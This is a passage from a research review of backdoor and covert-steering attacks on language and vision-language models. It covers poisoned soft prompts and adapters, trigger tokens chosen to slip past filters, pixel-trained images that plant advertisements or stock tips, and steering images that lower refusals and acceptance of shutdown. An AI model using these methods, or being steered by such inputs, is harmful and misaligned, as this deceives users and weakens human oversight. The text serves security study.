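*SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack of this kind, delivered in a model file that victims download. The attacker trains a single vector and stores it as the embedding of an existing token. The attack then runs whenever that token appears in the input. Without the token, the model behaves exactly as before, and the altered models matched the originals on a standard set of language tests. Yang and colleagues say they leave the weights unchanged, which is true only if the embedding table doesn't count as part of the weights.

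The experiments used four text-only models (two sizes of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral). Each attack used 10 examples and one graphics processor. When the goal was to make the model produce a fixed false or threatening sentence, the overlap between its outputs and that sentence scored between 0.961 and 1.000, where 1 is a perfect match. The smaller Vicuna model produced the exact sentence in 999 of 1,000 cases.

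A fixed sentence is easy to notice, so two further tests come closer to covert steering. In one, the models had to answer the question in the style of a pirate and did so in 84 to 99 of 100 cases. In the other, the answers had to include the false claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election. One reply stated this as fact and then discussed voter turnout in an ordinary tone. Yang and colleagues checked these replies by hand and report that their success varied, but give no success rate.

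The attacker can choose the trigger token after training the vector. A rare token, such as "é", keeps users from setting off the attack by accident, but it is easier to detect. A filter that deletes improbable words removed "é" from 99% of inputs, but when the trigger was "Thanks." or "Thx.", the removal rate fell to as little as 3%. Polite users would type those words on their own, so a common token suits an attacker who wants to reach strangers.

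### Poisoned prompts in image classifiers and object detectors

Attacks on models that process images have mostly targeted systems that choose labels instead of writing answers. Two recent ones train the soft prompt on a sum of two losses:

L = L_clean + λ · L_backdoor

L_clean falls as the model does better on ordinary images, and L_backdoor falls as the model becomes more likely to give the attacker's chosen output on images that contain a trigger, a small added pattern. The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses. Both attacks also train the trigger so that it works well with the vectors.

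*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and Wang, 2025) attacked federated prompt learning, in which several participants jointly train a soft prompt without sharing their data. Each participant trains a prompt on its own images and sends it to a server, which averages the prompts and returns the result for the next round. A malicious participant submits poisoned vectors. Averaging dilutes them, but the participant can submit more in every round, and the experiment ran for 100 rounds.

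Zhang, Zhao and Wang tested two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with short texts, by using it to categorize images from eight sets. In 10 of the 16 combinations of version and image set, more than 90% of triggered images received the attacker's label. The rate ranged from 32% on photos of pets with one version to 99.5% on satellite images with the other.

The effect on ordinary images is less certain. On one general image set, accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 90.9%. But for a set of flower photos, the paper reports the poisoned prompt's accuracy as 61.1% in one place and 91.8% in another.

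In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2026) considered a customer who hires an outsider to adapt a model. The customer hands over a few hundred labelled images and gets back a working detector with a backdoor. Their main target was Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around whatever objects a user names in text. They added 50 learned vectors at each layer of the image encoder and four before each object's name in the text. A small network adjusts those four to suit the image.

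The trigger was a visible patch at the centre of an object. It began at 20% of the object's height and width, because a model learns to respond to a large patch more easily, and shrank to 10% late in training. Across six sets of images, the detector gave the attacker's label to between 75% and 100% of the marked objects. In every set, it was also more accurate on ordinary images than before the adaptation, so a customer who tested it on such images would have seen the improvement they expected.

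On a set of vehicle photos, the attack trained about 200,000 parameters and succeeded in 79% of cases. Fine-tuning 21 million or 36 million of the model's weights instead gave success rates of 67% and 74%. The attack's success fell to 8% when only the text half of the model had learned vectors, and to 64% when only the image half did. It also depended heavily on the wording of the user's request. Success fell from 79% to 4% when the user asked for "A Bus" instead of "Bus", but only to 71% for "Buses". Raj and Arora suspect that the vectors were fitted too closely to one name, and expect that training on several variants would fix this.

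| Attack | Models tested | Output | How the vectors reach the victim | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Vicuna, Llama 2, Mistral | Text, from text only | A republished model file | A token in the user's text |
| Zhang, Zhao and Wang | CLIP | A category | Joint training | A learned pattern in the image |
| Raj and Arora | Grounding DINO, GLIP | Boxes with labels | Outsourced adaptation | A patch on an object |
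| Yao and colleagues | InternVL3, SmolVLM2, Qwen3-VL | Text, from images and text | A service that accepts embeddings, or a compromised server | A subject plus a request for advice |

Only Yao and colleagues tested VLMs that write answers, and the largest of these had 8 billion parameters. The classifier and detector results show that a few learned vectors can link an image pattern to a chosen label. But a person can see that a bus has been mislabeled, so these results are little evidence of whether people would accept an advertisement as part of a helpful answer.

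### Who can supply embeddings

Yao and colleagues cite Google's Vertex AI as a service that accepts outside embeddings, but Google's current documentation doesn't support this. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a customer uploads a file of examples and chooses a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data and the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. The customer has no option to upload vectors, and according to a Google Cloud white paper, Google's own machines train and store the adapter. For open models such as Llama 3.1, Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists full fine-tuning, a common type of adapter called LoRA, and training on a larger model's outputs, but not soft prompts.

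The term "prompt tuning" may have caused some confusion, because *Vertex AI Prompt Optimizer*, an announcement on Google's developer forum, uses it for a tool that automatically rewrites text prompts. A malicious customer could still upload poisoned examples to Google's tuning service, but this would produce a poisoned adapter rather than a soft prompt.

Tools for running open models are more permissive. vLLM is an open-source program that companies use to serve such models from their own machines. Its guide, *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, explains that the program accepts raw embeddings if the operator turns on a setting. The embeddings can go anywhere in a conversation, including the system message. An earlier version of the guide describes the feature without support for chat messages, so this access has grown. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* and AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* describe the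 same option for those companies' products, which both rely on vLLM.

The vLLM guide warns operators to enable the setting only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. That reason does not cover a poisoned soft prompt, which would have the right shape. NVIDIA says that another of its serving products checks the format and size of submitted embeddings, then skips the step that processes text. The company says this improves privacy because readable user data never reaches the server. It also means that a filter that searches prompts for suspicious words would have no text to check.

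A server that accepts embeddings doesn't by itself let one user attack another. The vectors affect only the request they arrive with, so someone who submits a poisoned soft prompt steers only their own conversation. To steer other people's conversations, an attacker must control part of the software that assembles their requests. In NVIDIA's setup, a program receives users' text, converts it into embeddings and forwards them to the model. An intruder who controlled that program could add vectors to every request. Adding written instructions there would take less work, and the main advantage of vectors would be that nobody could read them.

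An attacker could avoid breaking in by persuading an operator to install the vectors. For example, the attacker could publish a soft prompt that improves a popular open model's performance on recipes but also has the advertisement trained into it. This resembles the outsourced adaptation that Raj and Arora studied. The attack requires an operator who wants a ready-made soft prompt and has a system that can use one.

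Shared adapter files are probably the more practical route. An adapter changes how the model processes its input, so the operator doesn't need a server that accepts embeddings. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists the growing use of lightweight adapters among the reasons poisoning is a greater risk for multimodal models. Developers also readily download altered models from strangers. Yang and colleagues counted 1.4 million downloads of the official Llama 2 chat model in March 2024, and 248,000 of a compressed version published by a single user.

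Yao and colleagues tested LoRA adapters on the 2-billion-parameter InternVL3. The smallest had 9.2 million trained parameters, 0.5% of the model's total, and reached an F1 score of 0.95 for the advertisement, compared with 0.97 for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the underlying questions was 66% to 70% with the adapters and 82% with ordinary fine-tuning. They don't report the accuracy of an adapter trained on clean data, so the loss may come from LoRA itself rather than the poisoned data. A developer who downloaded such an adapter would also have no clean version to compare it with.

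## Images trained to act as soft prompts

An altered photo can steer a VLM as a soft prompt does, and posting a photo is much easier than getting a soft prompt into someone else's assistant. Zhang and colleagues make small pixel changes to ordinary photos so that a VLM answers questions about them with a chosen slant. They call the results self-interpreting images.

Developers of VLMs were already describing visual tokens as soft prompts. *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for the output of its projection layer, and *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses it for its visual features. Both groups trained the component that produces these vectors, whereas an attacker leaves that component unchanged and trains the image.

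A 336 × 336 pixel image, the input size for one version of LLaVA, contains 338,688 colour values. That is more than twice as many numbers as a 32-vector soft prompt for Qwen3.5 contains, but the attacker has less freedom in choosing them. The encoder can't produce every possible vector, each pixel can change only slightly, and the resulting vectors must still convey what the image shows.

### How the training works

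An attacker might want a model to sound positive about a photo of a lake, but doesn't know what people will ask about it. Zhang and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write 100 questions about the subject of each photo and answer them all with the chosen slant. A separate evaluator model checked the answers, and if fewer than 80% showed the slant, the researchers generated a new set. They used 40% of the question-answer pairs for training and the rest for testing.

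The loss is the same as in prompt tuning, except that the adjustable part is now δ, the change to the pixels of photo x. For a question p with the desired answer y, it is:

L(δ) = − Σₜ log P( yₜ | x + δ, p, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ), with no value in δ larger than ε

Backpropagation runs from the answer back through the language model, the projection layer and the image encoder to each pixel. The software then applies projected gradient descent. It moves every colour value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss, and cuts back any change that exceeds the perturbation budget ε:

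δ ← clip( δ − α · sign(∇L(δ)), −ε, ε )

The researchers trained each image for 2,000 steps, with a step size of 1/255 and eight question-answer pairs per step. They usually let each colour value change by at most 32/255, about an eighth of its full range. They kept the model's weights frozen.

### Why the answers stay on topic

Earlier attacks trained images on fixed text. If the target is the same sentence for every question, the loss falls fastest when the model ignores both the question and what the picture shows. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with a diagram from their own paper. They altered one copy to force the reply that the paper is excellent, and LLaVA gave that reply even when asked what a term in the paper meant. When given an image made with a jailbreak method, which trains on a set of harmful sentences, LLaVA said the paper's main focus was the opinion that humans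 are a plague.

The newer method trains on 40 different answers. Each responds to its own question and mentions things in the photo, and they share only the slant. A change to the photo that made the lake unrecognisable would make answers about the lake less probable, which would raise the loss. Training therefore favours changes that add the slant but leave the rest of the answer dependent on the question and the picture.

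In one example, the researchers altered a photo of an apple to give LLaVA either a Democratic or a Republican bias. When asked for the apple's colour, the model said red under both biases. When asked what the colour represents, it said the redistribution of wealth under the Democratic bias and the blood of Americans who died for freedom under the Republican one. The bias appeared only where a question left room for interpretation, as one would expect from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's argument about spun models. Both interpretations are strange enough that many users would notice something wrong.

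### Success rates on three models

The main experiment used 15 photos, 12 aims and three open models from 2023: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Each photo needs a separate altered version for each aim. The test questions were new but concerned the same photos as the training questions. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions about the original photos, first with no instruction and then with a written instruction to answer in the desired way. A real attacker could not add that instruction to a user's question.

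The models mostly met three of the aims (neutral sentiment, English and formal language) without any attack, so results on those three show little about the attack's effect. The table gives success rates for the other nine.

| Aim | MiniGPT-4, text | MiniGPT-4, image | LLaVA, text | LLaVA, image | InstructBLIP, text | InstructBLIP, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 61% | 44% | 68% | 41% | 36% | 43% |
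| Negative | 16% | 33% | 25% | 5% | 2% | 18% |
| Informal | 60% | 18% | 2% | 36% | 99% | 21% |
| Spanish | 79% | 80% | 1% | 21% | 1% | 37% |
| French | 77% | 79% | 8% | 31% | 5% | 36% |
| Republican bias | 22% | 45% | 27% | 18% | 13% | 27% |
| Democratic bias | 15% | 38% | 37% | 15% | 10% | 37% |
| Advertisement | 36% | 51% | 9% | 33% | 1% | 49% |
| Web link | 11% | 22% | 9% | 25% | 1% | 31% |

The advertisement promoted Bitconnect, a defunct cryptocurrency scheme. MiniGPT-4 included it in 51% of answers with the trained image and in 36% with the written instruction. The image did better than the text in 20 of the 27 comparisons, but it succeeded more than half the time in only three of them, all on MiniGPT-4.

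The attack failed most clearly when the image was trained to make answers negative. LLaVA's answers were negative 3% of the time with the original photo and only 5% with the trained one. On InstructBLIP, the rate fell from 26% to 18%, the opposite of the intended effect. These results may partly reflect the sentiment classifier, which was built for tweets and might rate calmly worded criticism as neutral.

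The written instructions were also a weak baseline. When asked to write formally, InstructBLIP did so in 13% of answers, compared with 94% without any instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that all three models could not recognise even plain black text on a white background. An attack using visible or faint lettering would therefore have failed on them, but a trained image doesn't depend on the model's ability to read.

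### Whether the model still sees the picture

Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to check whether each answer related to the subject of the photo and addressed the question. About 96% of answers for the trained images passed this check, compared with none for images made with the jailbreak method under the same perturbation budget.

The paper doesn't report how many answers were both slanted and relevant, as covert steering requires, but the separate rates set a minimum. If 51% of MiniGPT-4's answers contained the advertisement and 96% were relevant, at least 47% (51 + 96 − 100) contained the advertisement and were relevant. Some of those answers may still have been false or bizarre.

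The researchers also asked the models whether a label such as "lake" described the trained image. LLaVA agreed in 96% of cases, compared with 100% for the original photos, and InstructBLIP agreed in 83%, compared with 93%. MiniGPT-4 was unreliable even with the originals, agreeing in 69% of cases, compared with 67% for the trained images.

The researchers also compared the encoder's output for each trained image with its output for the original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. On MiniGPT-4, the average was 0.58, compared with 0.69 for an original photo and a blurred, flipped or otherwise processed copy, and 0.54 for two unrelated photos. By this measure, the trained images were only slightly more similar to their originals than unrelated photos are to each other, though Zhang and colleagues call the loss slight. The answers stayed on topic, so the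 vectors must have kept the information the questions required, but they may have lost finer details.

### Smaller changes and other models

A tighter limit on the changes makes them harder to see but weakens the attack. The researchers tested this on MiniGPT-4 with two kinds of limit. One caps the change to each colour value, as above. The other caps the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make larger changes where they matter most.

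| Limit | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per value, 16/255 | 26% | 27% | 54% |
| Per value, 32/255 | 44% | 33% | 70% |
| L2 norm, 6 | 25% | 20% | 76% |
| L2 norm, 12 | 40% | 20% | 78% |
| L2 norm, 24 | 83% | 35% | 72% |

Earlier research by Sharif and colleagues found that changes with an L2 norm of 6 are less noticeable to people than changes of 16/255 per value. At an L2 norm of 6, 25% of answers were positive. The paper gives the rate for unaltered photos as 8% in this comparison and as 18% in the main results, so the gain is between 7 and 17 percentage points. The strongest attack more than tripled the 25% rate, but it needed an L2 norm four times as large.

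Zhang and colleagues tested whether images trained on the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 would also steer five other models. Positive answers rose from 13% to 47% on LLaVA and from 11% to 31% on InstructBLIP. The attack had almost no effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the only commercial model tested, where positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and negative answers rose only from 5% to 6%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may process images differently before encoding them, or may use a different kind of encoder.

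The results on open models may overstate how well the attack works, because the researchers saved ten versions of each trained image from different points in the training and reported the most successful. An attacker who couldn't query the victim's model wouldn't know which version to choose. The selection may also explain why images trained on MiniGPT-4 made 42% of InstructBLIP's answers negative, while images trained on InstructBLIP itself made only 18% negative. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP also use the same type of image encoder, which should make transfer between them easier.

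### Training against the opposite answer

A later method suggests that the failure with negative answers was not due to some fixed property of LLaVA. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, give each training question two answers, one with the attacker's preference and one with the opposite. A city photo, for instance, comes with one answer that calls city life hectic and impersonal and another that calls it vibrant. With r₊ for the wanted answer, r₋ for the opposite one and q for the question, the loss is:

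L(δ) = − log σ( log [ P(r₊ | x + δ, q) ÷ P(r₊ | x, q) ] − β · log [ P(r₋ | x + δ, q) ÷ P(r₋ | x, q) ] )

The first ratio measures how much the alteration raises the probability of the wanted answer, and the second does the same for the opposite answer. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the opposite answer counts. The loss falls as the wanted answer becomes more likely and the opposite answer less likely. Zhang and colleagues' loss includes only the wanted answer.

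Lan and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the attacker's preference. With the city photo, where the attacker wanted criticism, the score rose from 1.06 to 4.00 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and from 1.00 to 3.77 for Llama 3.2, a newer model with 11 billion parameters. With a system prompt asking for the same attitude, the scores were only 1.02 and 1.48, respectively. GPT-4o also gave higher scores for detail, so these results aren't comparable with the success rates above.

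Whether the system prompt or the trained image looks stronger can depend on the test. The system prompt sometimes did better when the models had to choose between two prewritten answers. With a portrait, Llama 3.2 chose the critical answer 83% of the time under the system prompt and 50% of the time with the trained image, although its free text was more critical with the image than with the system prompt.

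Lan and colleagues also trained a single border that an attacker can place around many different pictures. On landscapes that weren't in the training data, it raised LLaVA's score from 1.10 to 4.25. This saves the attacker from training each picture separately, but the border is visible.

### Do the images unlock suppressed abilities?

InstructBLIP added the advertisement to 1% of its answers when given a written instruction and to 49% when given a trained image. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this difference arises because training on image descriptions suppressed some of the language model's ability to follow instructions, and their images restore it.

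Other research on LLaVA supports the first half of this idea. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models with LLaVA's visual instruction tuning and then gave them arbitrary labelling rules, such as answering "negative" when a film review is positive. The tuned models followed these rules markedly less well than the originals. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports a similar loss in reasoning, which was greater in stronger language models.

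The conjecture fits the other two models less well. Zhu and colleagues built MiniGPT-4 by training only a projection layer, and Dai and colleagues built InstructBLIP by training only the component that extracts visual features for the language model. Both groups kept the language model frozen, so visual training can't have degraded its weights. Yet InstructBLIP shows some of the largest gaps between text and image.

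A modified version of the conjecture could still be correct. InstructBLIP's visual vectors are themselves a trained soft prompt, and many of its training tasks called for short answers. The vectors may push the frozen model towards brief descriptions whatever the text requests, and an altered image may remove that push. The image would then be undoing the effect of another soft prompt rather than restoring a lost ability.

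*Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* (Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a picture can suppress an ability. The researchers asked four LLaVA-style models the same questions with either a picture or a written description of it. The picture made the models more likely to reply in the wrong language, usually by 6 to 53 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. The researchers then computed the difference between a model's internal states when it processed the same sentence in the desired language and in English. Adding this difference during generation reversed 65% of the drop in correct-language replies in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and 42% in the 13-billion-parameter one. They changed no weights, so the models must already have been able to answer in those languages. This makes it plausible that Zhang and colleagues'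 Spanish and French images worked by recovering an existing ability.

Unequal tuning may be a simpler explanation for much of the rest. Each image went through 2,000 rounds of optimisation on answers written by ChatGPT, while the text was a single untuned instruction. Chen and colleagues' automated search showed how much a written instruction can improve over many attempts, so a fair comparison would give the text a similar search. To test the conjecture directly, researchers would also need to give the written instruction to the original language model, with a description in place of the photo. Zhang and colleagues do not report either test.

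Training an image to act as a soft prompt probably can't make a model do something entirely new. According to the summary of the theory in *Skill Neologisms* (2026), soft prompts require a task not too different from those in the model's original training. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), researchers trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases. Soft prompts improved the predictions on new tasks, but could not fully adapt a network to coins that were always one of two types. Advertising, flattery and political bias are common in the text that language models learn from, so this limit offers little protection against covert steering.

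### Steering vectors

The difference that Hinck and colleagues added is an example of a steering vector. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To make a steering vector, researchers run the model on pairs of examples that differ in one respect, such as agreeing or disagreeing with the user, and subtract the activations for one from those for the other. They then add the result v to the activations h at a chosen layer, multiplied by a strength α:

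h′ = h + α · v

This pushes the model's answers towards one side of the contrast. It requires control of the software while the model is running, so an outsider can't do it to someone else's assistant.

Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, trained images to produce the same activations. They began with a neutral image x₀, recorded the activations h it produced with each prompt p, and added the steering vector to get a target. They then adjusted the image x to bring its own activations closer to that target:

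L(x) = Σ λₗ · ‖ hₗ(x, p) − ( hₗ(x₀, p) + vₗ ) ‖²

The sum runs over a set of prompts, chosen layers l with weights λₗ, and tokens near the point where the two kinds of answer diverge. Training the image doesn't use the final answer. The finished image can be used without access to the model's internals.

The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for three behaviours: refusing requests, agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy), and accepting commands to shut down. Each test question came with two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The score is the model's probability for the answer showing the behaviour as a percentage of its combined probability for both, so a model with no preference scores 50.

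In a follow-up, *VISOR++*, Balakrishnan and Phute (2025) trained a single image for both models by adding the models' losses together. The table shows the scores when the aim was to reduce each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Model | No steering | System prompt | Steering vector | Image for one model | Image for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | LLaVA-1.5 | 64.3 | 69.8 | 33.4 | 41.7 | 35.3 |
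| Refusal | Idefics2 | 52.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Accepting shutdown | LLaVA-1.5 | 52.3 | 49.8 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 36.5 |
| Accepting shutdown | Idefics2 | 45.6 | 41.6 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 37.0 |
| Sycophancy | LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 39.4 | 39.3 | 62.3 |
| Sycophancy | Idefics2 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 58.1 |

Images trained for one model worked nearly as well as the steering vectors, or better. The shared image also worked well except on sycophancy, where training had not finished after 20,000 steps. System prompts barely reduced any behaviour, and those meant to reduce refusal slightly increased it.

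System prompts competed much better with the images when the aim was to increase a behaviour. On LLaVA-1.5, a system prompt raised the refusal score to 82.4 and the image raised it to 83.1. For accepting shutdown, the prompt scored 60.8 and the image 60.2. Neither method noticeably increased sycophancy. Balakrishnan and Phute therefore overstate their result when they write that images substantially outperform system prompts in all conditions. They also searched for the best layers, strengths and token positions for the images, but used a single untuned line for each system prompt.

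They checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. LLaVA-1.5 answered 49.1% correctly with a neutral image and between 49.0% and 49.4% with the steering images from the first study. Idefics2 scored 48.5% with the neutral image and 48.5% or 48.6% with the steering images. The steering images evidently leave general knowledge intact. But the exam consists of text questions, so it doesn't test whether a model can still describe a second picture well, or whether an image that reduces refusals also changes the model's tone in ordinary conversations.

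These images are also less covert than altered photos. Balakrishnan and Phute didn't need a particular picture, so they set the perturbation budget at 255/255, which lets any pixel take any value. The result doesn't have to resemble the starting image, which was grey with random noise. A user would have no reason to upload such a picture and ask about it, so an attacker would need an application that attaches it to every request. The two studies also measured only preferences between ready-made answers. They show that pixels can reproduce a change in a model's internal state, but not that people would find the resulting free-text answers normal.

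An operator could steer a closed model this way only if the image transferred to it, and so far the images hardly transfer. Balakrishnan and Phute tried the shared images on seven other models, again aiming to reduce each behaviour. On the four open models, most scores fell by 1 to 5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed by 1.6 points on shutdown and not at all on the other two behaviours. GPT-4 Turbo changed most, by 7.6 points on shutdown and 7.0 on sycophancy. The sycophancy test had only 50 questions, so 7 points is three or four answers.

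## Whether trained images survive long conversations and work on closed models

Someone who posts a trained image doesn't know what people will ask about it or which model they will use. Zhang and colleagues trained on many questions per photo, but all were about the photo. The resulting images had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Studies from 2026 make more progress on both problems, though mostly in separate experiments.

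### A message that waits for its topic

The attack by Schlarmann and Hein, Visual Memory Injection, exploits the fact that a picture normally stays in the model's input for the whole conversation. The attacker chooses a trigger question, such as "Which stock should I buy?", and a reply to plant, such as advice to buy GameStop shares. The attacker also chooses a question that people are likely to ask first, such as where a photo of a landmark was taken, and supplies the correct answer. Training then searches for a change δ to the pixels of photo x that makes both replies likely:

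maximise log P( y₁ | t₁, x + δ ) + log P( y* | c ⊕ t*, x + δ ), with no value in δ larger than ε

Here t₁ and y₁ are the first question and its correct answer, t* and y* are the trigger question and the planted reply, and c is the conversation before the trigger. Without the first term, the loss would not penalize the message for appearing in other replies.

The length of the conversation c varies during training. It starts with only the opening question and answer. Every five steps, the software adds an unrelated question, such as how to fix slow Wi-Fi, and the model's normal answer. When c reaches eight turns, the software cuts it back to the opening question and answer. This keeps the image from depending on the trigger question arriving at a particular point.

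Schlarmann and Hein removed these features one at a time on Qwen3-VL. An image trained only to produce the planted reply failed almost completely after the first turn. Adding the normal first answer helped in very short conversations, and adding a fixed eight-turn conversation helped considerably at all lengths. Varying the length of the added conversation worked best, especially in longer conversations. Training for 8,000 steps instead of 2,000 brought no consistent gain and made the attack less successful in conversations about holiday planning, which the training had not included.

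### Why the image must stay silent on other topics

Schlarmann and Hein count an attack as successful only if the model doesn't mention the planted message before the trigger question, because a user who asked about Wi-Fi and got a reply mentioning GameStop would know something was wrong. The image trained only on the planted reply sometimes made the model give the message at the right time, but it also made the message appear in other replies more often than any other version did.

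Most leaks happened early. The share of conversations without a leak hardly changed as conversations grew longer, so an image that causes no leak in the first few turns will probably cause none before the trigger.

A stock recommendation passes the keyword search only if it contains "GameStop" and none of the listed alternatives, such as Nvidia or Apple. To check the scoring, four people read 56 replies from conversations that the software had counted as successes. They agreed with its scoring of the planted message every time and rated 95.2% of the replies on other topics as helpful. They saw no conversations counted as failures, so the check can't show how many successes the software missed.

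Keyword checks also miss subtler side effects. In one published conversation, the picture showed the Metropol Parasol, a landmark in Seville. When the user asked for affordable holiday destinations in Europe, Qwen2.5-VL recommended Seville and brought up the landmark again. The reply passed the check because it didn't mention GameStop.

### Results on three open models

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, all with about 8 billion parameters. The researchers altered 20 everyday photos to make the models recommend a phone or a car, and 20 landmark photos to make them recommend a stock or a vote for the National Freedom Party. They changed each colour value by at most 8/255, a quarter of the limit that Zhang and colleagues usually used. The test conversations had up to 27 turns, and the model wrote all its own replies.

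Schlarmann and Hein plot the success rates by turn and target as curves instead of listing them. The attack succeeded with at least some images for every combination of model and target, including with more than 10,000 tokens between the image and the trigger question. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than Qwen2.5-VL. Success fell only slightly when the researchers reworded both the opening question and the trigger question in three ways.

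An attacker doesn't need every image to work. The researchers point out that someone with a copy of the model can test many altered pictures and post only the successful ones.

The models often invented reasons for the planted advice. LLaVA-OneVision recommended GameStop in one conversation and added, "I already bought some for myself earlier today." Qwen2.5-VL listed safety features of the Apple iCar, which does not exist. But the planted replies are blunt, and these models normally decline to recommend a stock, so a regular user might notice the change. One attempt to plant the iCar failed when Qwen3-VL recommended an Apple iMac as a car and then described it as a desktop computer.

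Images trained on Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. A company that builds a private assistant on a public model may therefore be vulnerable to such images even if it never releases its own weights.

### After the picture has gone

Some systems drop old images from the model's input to save memory in long conversations. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this stops the attack by blocking Qwen3-VL's access to the image just before the trigger question. The original kind of image then never produced its message.

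They then trained new images with the picture blocked at that point. These images could still affect later replies through the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. The model computes the cached values for the early replies before the picture is blocked, so those values can depend on the picture. With the new images, the stock and party messages appeared in about 80% to 90% of conversations, and the car and phone messages in about 40% to 60%. The rates were in these ranges even when the picture was available only during the model's first answer. The researchers used landmarks for the stock and party messages and everyday photos for the other two, so either the pictures or the messages could explain the gap.

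Training on longer conversations made the effect last longer. When training included up to 12 unrelated turns, 85% of the landmark photos still produced the stock tip after 100 turns, counting the best of three training attempts for each image. The average over all attempts was 42%.

Dobre and colleagues also had the model summarise the conversation, after which it could use only the system prompt, the summary and any later turns. Keeping the cached values for the summary was enough for the attack to continue. The message appeared in 89% of conversations when the picture was visible until the model finished the summary, and in 70% when it was visible only during the first answer. A conversation counted as a failure if the message appeared in the summary, so the model could not have copied it from there. These rates again use the best of three attempts. They fell to 64% and 57% when the researchers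 also required coherent text and acceptable replies throughout.

The attack depends on the cached values. When the researchers took a conversation produced with an altered image and recomputed the cache using the same words and the original image, the message never appeared. Deleting a suspicious image therefore stops the attack only if the system also recomputes the cached values for everything after it, which takes extra time and computing power.

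### One reply to every question

*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles unknown questions differently, by making the reply depend less on the question. When a VLM writes a word, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much the token influences that word. Wang and colleagues trained images to force a fixed reply and found that, in some middle layers, the reply came to depend more on the image than on the question. The attack failed when a new question disrupted this pattern.

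They therefore added a penalty that applies whenever the image receives too little attention:

L = L_reply + λ · Σ max( 0, r − A_image ÷ A_text )²

L_reply is the usual loss for the desired reply, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A_image is the average attention on an image token, A_text is the average attention on a question token, and r is the ratio the attacker wants. The sum covers the chosen parts of the model and every token of the reply. The table compares this method with ordinary projected gradient descent, which uses L_reply alone.

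| Model | Method | Same question as in training | Similar question | Question unrelated to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Ordinary | 69% | 52% | 24% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention hijacking | 98% | 86% | 67% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Ordinary | 93% | 34% | 4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention hijacking | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Ordinary | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention hijacking | 88% | 79% | 66% |

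These rates are higher than most others for trained images, but they measure success at making the model give the same reply to everything, which is much less useful for covert steering. One of the target replies, "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", might pass for an ordinary refusal, but it would make the assistant useless instead of slanting its advice. The method also weakens the model's attention to the question, which the model needs in order to give a planted message only when a certain topic comes up.

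### Building images on substitute models

Without a closed model's weights, researchers train the image on open substitutes and hope that it transfers. Most recent attacks of this kind leave out the language model and use only image encoders. The attacker picks a second picture x*, and training makes the encoders' output for the altered photo resemble their output for x*:

maximise Σₘ similarity( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x*) ), with no value in δ larger than ε

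The sum runs over several encoders fₘ, because a change that works on all of them is more likely to work on an unknown one.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used five substitute models, including three versions of CLIP. The researchers matched groups of image patches as well as each picture's overall features, and varied the brightness and colour balance during training. The budget was 16/255, twice that of Visual Memory Injection. They asked each commercial model to describe 1,000 altered photos and the 1,000 pictures they were meant to imitate. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of each pair of descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. In August 2026 the researchers repeated the test on newer models.

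| Developer | Main test | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 70% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 82% | Claude Opus 5: 76% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 78% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81% |

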